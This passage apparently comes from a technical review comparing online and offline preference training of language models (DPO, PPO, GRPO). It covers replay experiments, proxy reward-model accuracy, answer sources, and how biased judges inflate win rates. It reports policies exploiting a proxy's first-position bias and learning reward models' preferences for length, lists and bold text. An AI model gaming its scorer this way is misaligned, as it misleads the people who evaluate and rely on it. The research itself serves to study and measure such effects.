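A second experiment by Tang and colleagues does use labels from the same proxy scorer for both routes. They saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000 pairs over 4,000 steps, with their labels. Training offline on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because each update starts from the same weights and uses the same data. When the researchers checked this, the two runs differed only by small numerical errors in the hardware.

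They then shuffled the pairs and trained offline again with the same answers, labels and loss. On most datasets, the resulting policies did little better than ordinary offline ones and stayed well below the online curve, but on the chat data they came much closer to it. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers do not have to come from the latest policy.

The result rules out the explanation that online training does better just because it includes more varied answers, since the replayed data had the same variety. The replayed pairs were not matched to the policy at the moment of each update. In the online run, a losing answer is one that the policy currently writes, so lowering its probability changes the policy's behaviour. In the shuffled run, many pairs come from later versions of the policy, which training has not yet reached. The loss can then be small because the policy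 has made an unlikely answer even less likely, without improving anything users would see.

A variant of the experiment supports this account. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only raises the winner's probability, the shuffled replay matched the online curve well. Order therefore seems to matter mainly when the loss also pushes losing answers down, as IPO and DPO do. It also mattered less for larger policies. As the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and the replay shrank on two of the three tasks tested. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank more slowly.

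The replay also bears on the idea that offline training is safe because the reward model never scores unusual answers. The offline policy received every error that the proxy made during the online run, including errors on answers written late in training. At equal KL divergence, its quality was still lower than the online policy's. Some of its changes must have been ones that did not raise the gold model's score, but the researchers measured win rates and not traits, so nobody knows whether those changes were the proxy's biases or random drift.

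Offline results also depended on which model wrote the answers. In one dataset, Tang and colleagues used the final online policy to write both answers in each pair and the gold model to label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the starting model, even though the answers were high-quality and the labels accurate. Pairs in which at least one answer came from the starting model worked much better. The usual offline recipe, in which the reference model writes all the answers, is therefore a favourable case for DPO.

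### How the proxy lost accuracy

The proxy was most accurate near its own training data and became less accurate as the policy drifted away from it. Tang and colleagues measured this on pairs from ten points in the online run, using the gold model's choices as the correct answers. They offer the drop in accuracy as a partial explanation for the decline in the online curves. Each point used only 64 prompts, so an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 5 points, and small changes in the curve mean little.

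Accuracy alone does not show whether the proxy's mistakes favour one trait, just as with the altered judges that Ding and colleagues tested. Comparing the lengths of the winners and losers in the mislabelled pairs would show whether the proxy's extra mistakes favoured longer answers.

The team did find one bias that online training exploited. Their proxy reads two answers at once and tended to favour the first. Shuffling the answers during the proxy's training reduced this bias but did not remove it, and online training exploited what remained, with what the researchers call unintended behaviour. Both answers come from the same policy, so a plain preference for the first position should only add noise, and the exploited part must have depended on the content of the answers. Their fix was to score each pair in both orders and use the difference.

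A policy's accuracy at ranking the pairs in a fixed dataset was also a poor guide to the quality of its answers. When Tang and colleagues used the policies as classifiers, the offline ones ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly and the online ones about half or fewer, but the online policies wrote better answers.

### PPO and DPO trained from the same comparisons

The advantage is smaller in larger models. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model, TÜLU 2, on five sets of comparisons. For each set, they trained one policy directly with DPO and another with PPO on the same prompts, using a reward model fitted to the same comparisons. They tested both policies on 11 benchmarks in six categories.

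PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. The two methods scored nearly the same in the other two categories. The whole safety lead comes from the Chatbot Arena data, on which PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other. Most of the truthfulness gap also comes from one dataset. Only the coding lead appears on all five.

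Like the main experiment by Tang and colleagues, this comparison did not use the same scorer for both methods. DPO learned from the annotators' choices, while PPO learned from a reward model that was trained on those choices and added its own errors. The comparison also did not match the policies' KL divergence from the starting model. Its results describe what a developer gets from each method with sensible settings, and the modest gap suggests that the large advantage in the smaller models may not fully carry over.

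### When on-policy pairs help

More recent experiments use DPO and the same reward model throughout and vary only which model writes the answers. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compares answer pairs written by the starting model with pairs from a pool of other models, with the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B choosing the winner of each pair. The paper calls the starting model's pairs on-policy, but they were sampled once, before training, as in the offline recipe. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on its own answers gave higher win rates on AlpacaEval's mathematics prompts (by 5.7 points) and coding prompts (by 7.0), while training on the other models' answers gave higher win rates on creative writing (by 2.9 points) and personal recommendations (by 3.3).

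The smaller gaps may be due to chance, because a category with 100 prompts would have a standard error of about 4.5 points at these win rates. The benefit of mixing the two kinds of pair is better supported. With the total number of pairs held constant, a half-and-half mixture had the highest length-controlled win rate on both starting models and both datasets. For the Tulu-3 model trained on UltraFeedback prompts, it reached 20.6%, compared with 15.2% for the model's own pairs and 14.2% for the other kind.

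Mixing in pairs from other models changes which of the reward model's biases the policy can learn. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, bold text was too rare in the starting model's own samples for offline DPO to learn much of the bias, but it may be common in pairs from other models. Li and Khashabi found that keeping only the 40% of outside pairs with the highest total scores improved the mixture further. If the reward model scored formatting too highly, that filter would keep a larger share of heavily formatted answers, both chosen and rejected. Li and Khashabi checked that longer answers did not explain the advantage of the model's own pairs, but they did not report how often the policies used lists or bold text.

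The best source of answers also depends on the starting model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained several models with DPO for two rounds, using either existing answers from other models or new answers from the policy. PairRM, a model that compares two answers, labelled both kinds of data. After one round, two of the models showed opposite patterns.

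| Model and source of the pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before training | 24.6% | 24.5% | 1,924 |
| Trained on other models' answers | 27.7% | 22.9% | 1,605 |
| Trained on its own answers | 34.0% | 34.5% | 2,014 |
| Zephyr-7B, before training | 8.1% | 4.3% | 824 |
| Trained on other models' answers | 20.8% | 20.0% | 1,903 |
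| Trained on its own answers | 13.7% | 9.9% | 1,278 |

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model rarely writes good answers itself, so it first needs varied answers that show it what the scorer prefers. Once it can write good answers, it learns more from comparing its own. In the second round, the Zephyr model that had trained on other models' answers gained 12.5 points from training on its own new answers, compared with 3.0 from another round on the old ones.

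They use PairRM to compare the policy's answers with the existing ones, then choose the source that wins more often. The policy's own answers won 62% of these comparisons for Llama-3 and 40% for Zephyr, which matches the pattern in the table. But PairRM also labels the training data. If it over-scored length, the bias would affect both the labels and the choice of source, favouring whichever source wrote longer answers.

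In these runs, Zephyr's answers grew by 1,079 characters with other models' pairs and by 454 with its own, while Llama-3's shrank with other models' pairs and grew slightly with its own. Training on a model's own answers therefore doesn't always add more length than training on other models' answers, plausibly because the latter moves a model toward the typical length of those answers.

Refreshing the answers once per block of training steps, instead of at every step, can reduce quality only slightly. In the semi-online runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, blocks of 10 steps gave a length-controlled win rate of 81.6% on chat prompts, close to online DPO's 83%. On mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers, blocks of 100 steps did as well as refreshing at every step. Blocks of 100 were too unstable on chat, where 32 steps already covered all the prompts.

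These results fit the finding by Tang and colleagues that light shuffling does no harm. They also suggest that blocks offer little protection from a biased reward model. Answers grew longer in both the semi-online and online chat runs, which the researchers attributed to their reward model's length bias.

### How the unit of comparison changes the ranking

One pair of training runs can support opposite conclusions. For example, suppose the starting model uses lists in 20% of its answers, and 50% of its answers are good whether or not they use lists. The reward model gives higher scores both to lists and to good answers.

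| | Online run | Offline run | Offline run, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with lists | 50% | 40% | 59% |
| Good answers | 80% | 60% | 67% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Points of list use added per point of quality | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The last column shows the offline run continued until its KL divergence from the starting model equals the online run's, with the log-odds of lists and of good answers rising in the same proportion as before.

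By the end of training, the online run had increased list use by 30 points and the offline run by 20. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, the offline route had increased it by 39 points and the online route by 30. The offline route also added more lists per point of quality. Which run added more lists per scored answer depends on how many answers the offline run scored. If both runs scored 100,000, the online run added more per answer. If the offline run scored only 50,000, it added 0.40 points per thousand answers, compared with 0.30 for the online run.

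These units are all valid, but they suit different purposes. The final rate of lists matters most to users, because they interact with the finished model. Bias at equal KL divergence is the most useful for understanding the routes, because it separates the direction of a policy's change from its size.

Dividing bias by KL divergence to get a single number does not work, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. Raising the list rate from 20% to 25% produces a divergence of 0.0074, or about 680 percentage points per unit of divergence. Raising it to 40% produces a divergence of 0.105, or about 190 points per unit. The same route would seem to transfer less than a third as much bias per unit simply because it trained for longer. Dividing by the square root of the divergence gives nearly equal values of 58 and 62, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted their curves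 against this square root. Comparing whole curves avoids the problem altogether.

KL divergence can also be hard to compare between policies whose answers differ in length. Tang and colleagues estimated it by summing the change at every token of an answer, so doubling the length of the answers roughly doubles the measured divergence if each token changes as much as before. A route that lengthens answers therefore appears to have moved further, even if it changes each token no more than the other route does.

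The Zephyr runs are an example of the same problem. Training on other models' answers added more than twice as many characters as training on the model's own answers. It also raised the length-controlled win rate more than twice as much, so one added about 85 characters per point and the other 81. A developer who looks only at final length would prefer the model's own pairs, even though the two add almost the same length per point of quality.

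Researchers also have to choose which point counts as the end of training. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the version of each policy with the highest length-adjusted reward, so their published comparison does not show the longest answers that each method reached. Ivison and colleagues continued their best PPO run for three passes through the prompts. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, but its accuracy on school mathematics peaked after the first pass, and its score on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, peaked after about half a pass.

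### When the judge shares the bias

A judge that favors lists will count added lists as added quality. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, gave list versions a 76% score in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Suppose a policy raises its list rate from 20% to 50% and changes nothing else. If this judge compares the policy's answers with the starting model's, and pairs where both or neither have a list count as ties, the policy wins about 58% of the time. An unbiased judge would give it 50%. The 8 extra points are transferred bias that looks like improvement, and dividing bias by this measure of quality would make the policy look better still.

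Ivison and colleagues found signs of this in their runs. Their reward models learned from GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judged AlpacaEval 2. When they weakened the KL penalty, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and was highest at the lowest beta they tried, while accuracy on school mathematics dropped. They attribute the rising win rate to the match between the training preferences and the judge. Part of that match may reflect real quality that GPT-4 judges correctly, but we can't tell how much from the win rate alone.

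The choice of judge could also have changed which reward model they recommended. A 70-billion-parameter reward model fitted to a mixture of datasets produced a policy with a 31.6% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 26.7% for one of the same size fitted to UltraFeedback alone. But the policy trained with the UltraFeedback model scored higher on school mathematics, at 58.0% compared with 51.5%, and had the better average over all the benchmarks.

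Lanchantin and colleagues saw a similar conflict. After online DPO on chat prompts alone, their model's Arena-Hard score, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 27.8 to 50.4, while its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together kept both high. The Arena-Hard score did not reflect the loss of mathematical accuracy, but these results do not show that a bias in the reward model caused that loss.

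The order of online DPO and GRPO on Arena-Hard depends on the judge. Online DPO led by 62.8 to 59.1 with GPT-4-1106, while GRPO led by 54.3 to 50.4 with GPT-4o. Offline DPO came well behind both with either judge, so that part of the ranking is more secure. But a second judge helps only if its biases differ from the first's, and two models from the same company may share a bias toward lists. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that this bias doesn't affect the ranking.

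Length-controlled win rates remove one shared bias by using a regression to estimate how often the judge would have preferred a model if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. This adjustment can reverse a conclusion. After training on other models' answers, Llama-3's raw win rate in the table above fell from 24.5% to 22.9%, while its length-controlled rate rose from 24.6% to 27.7%. Its answers had become about 300 characters shorter, which probably lowered its raw rate. A policy can still raise its length-controlled rate with bold text, lists or a confident tone.

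Measuring the traits directly removes the need for a judge. A program can compute answer length and the share of answers with lists or bold text, for both the trained policy and its control, at several KL divergences from the starting model. Accuracy on tasks that a program can check would show whether the model also improved on those tasks. Traits such as sycophancy need a classifier, and researchers would have to check that length and format do not affect its output.
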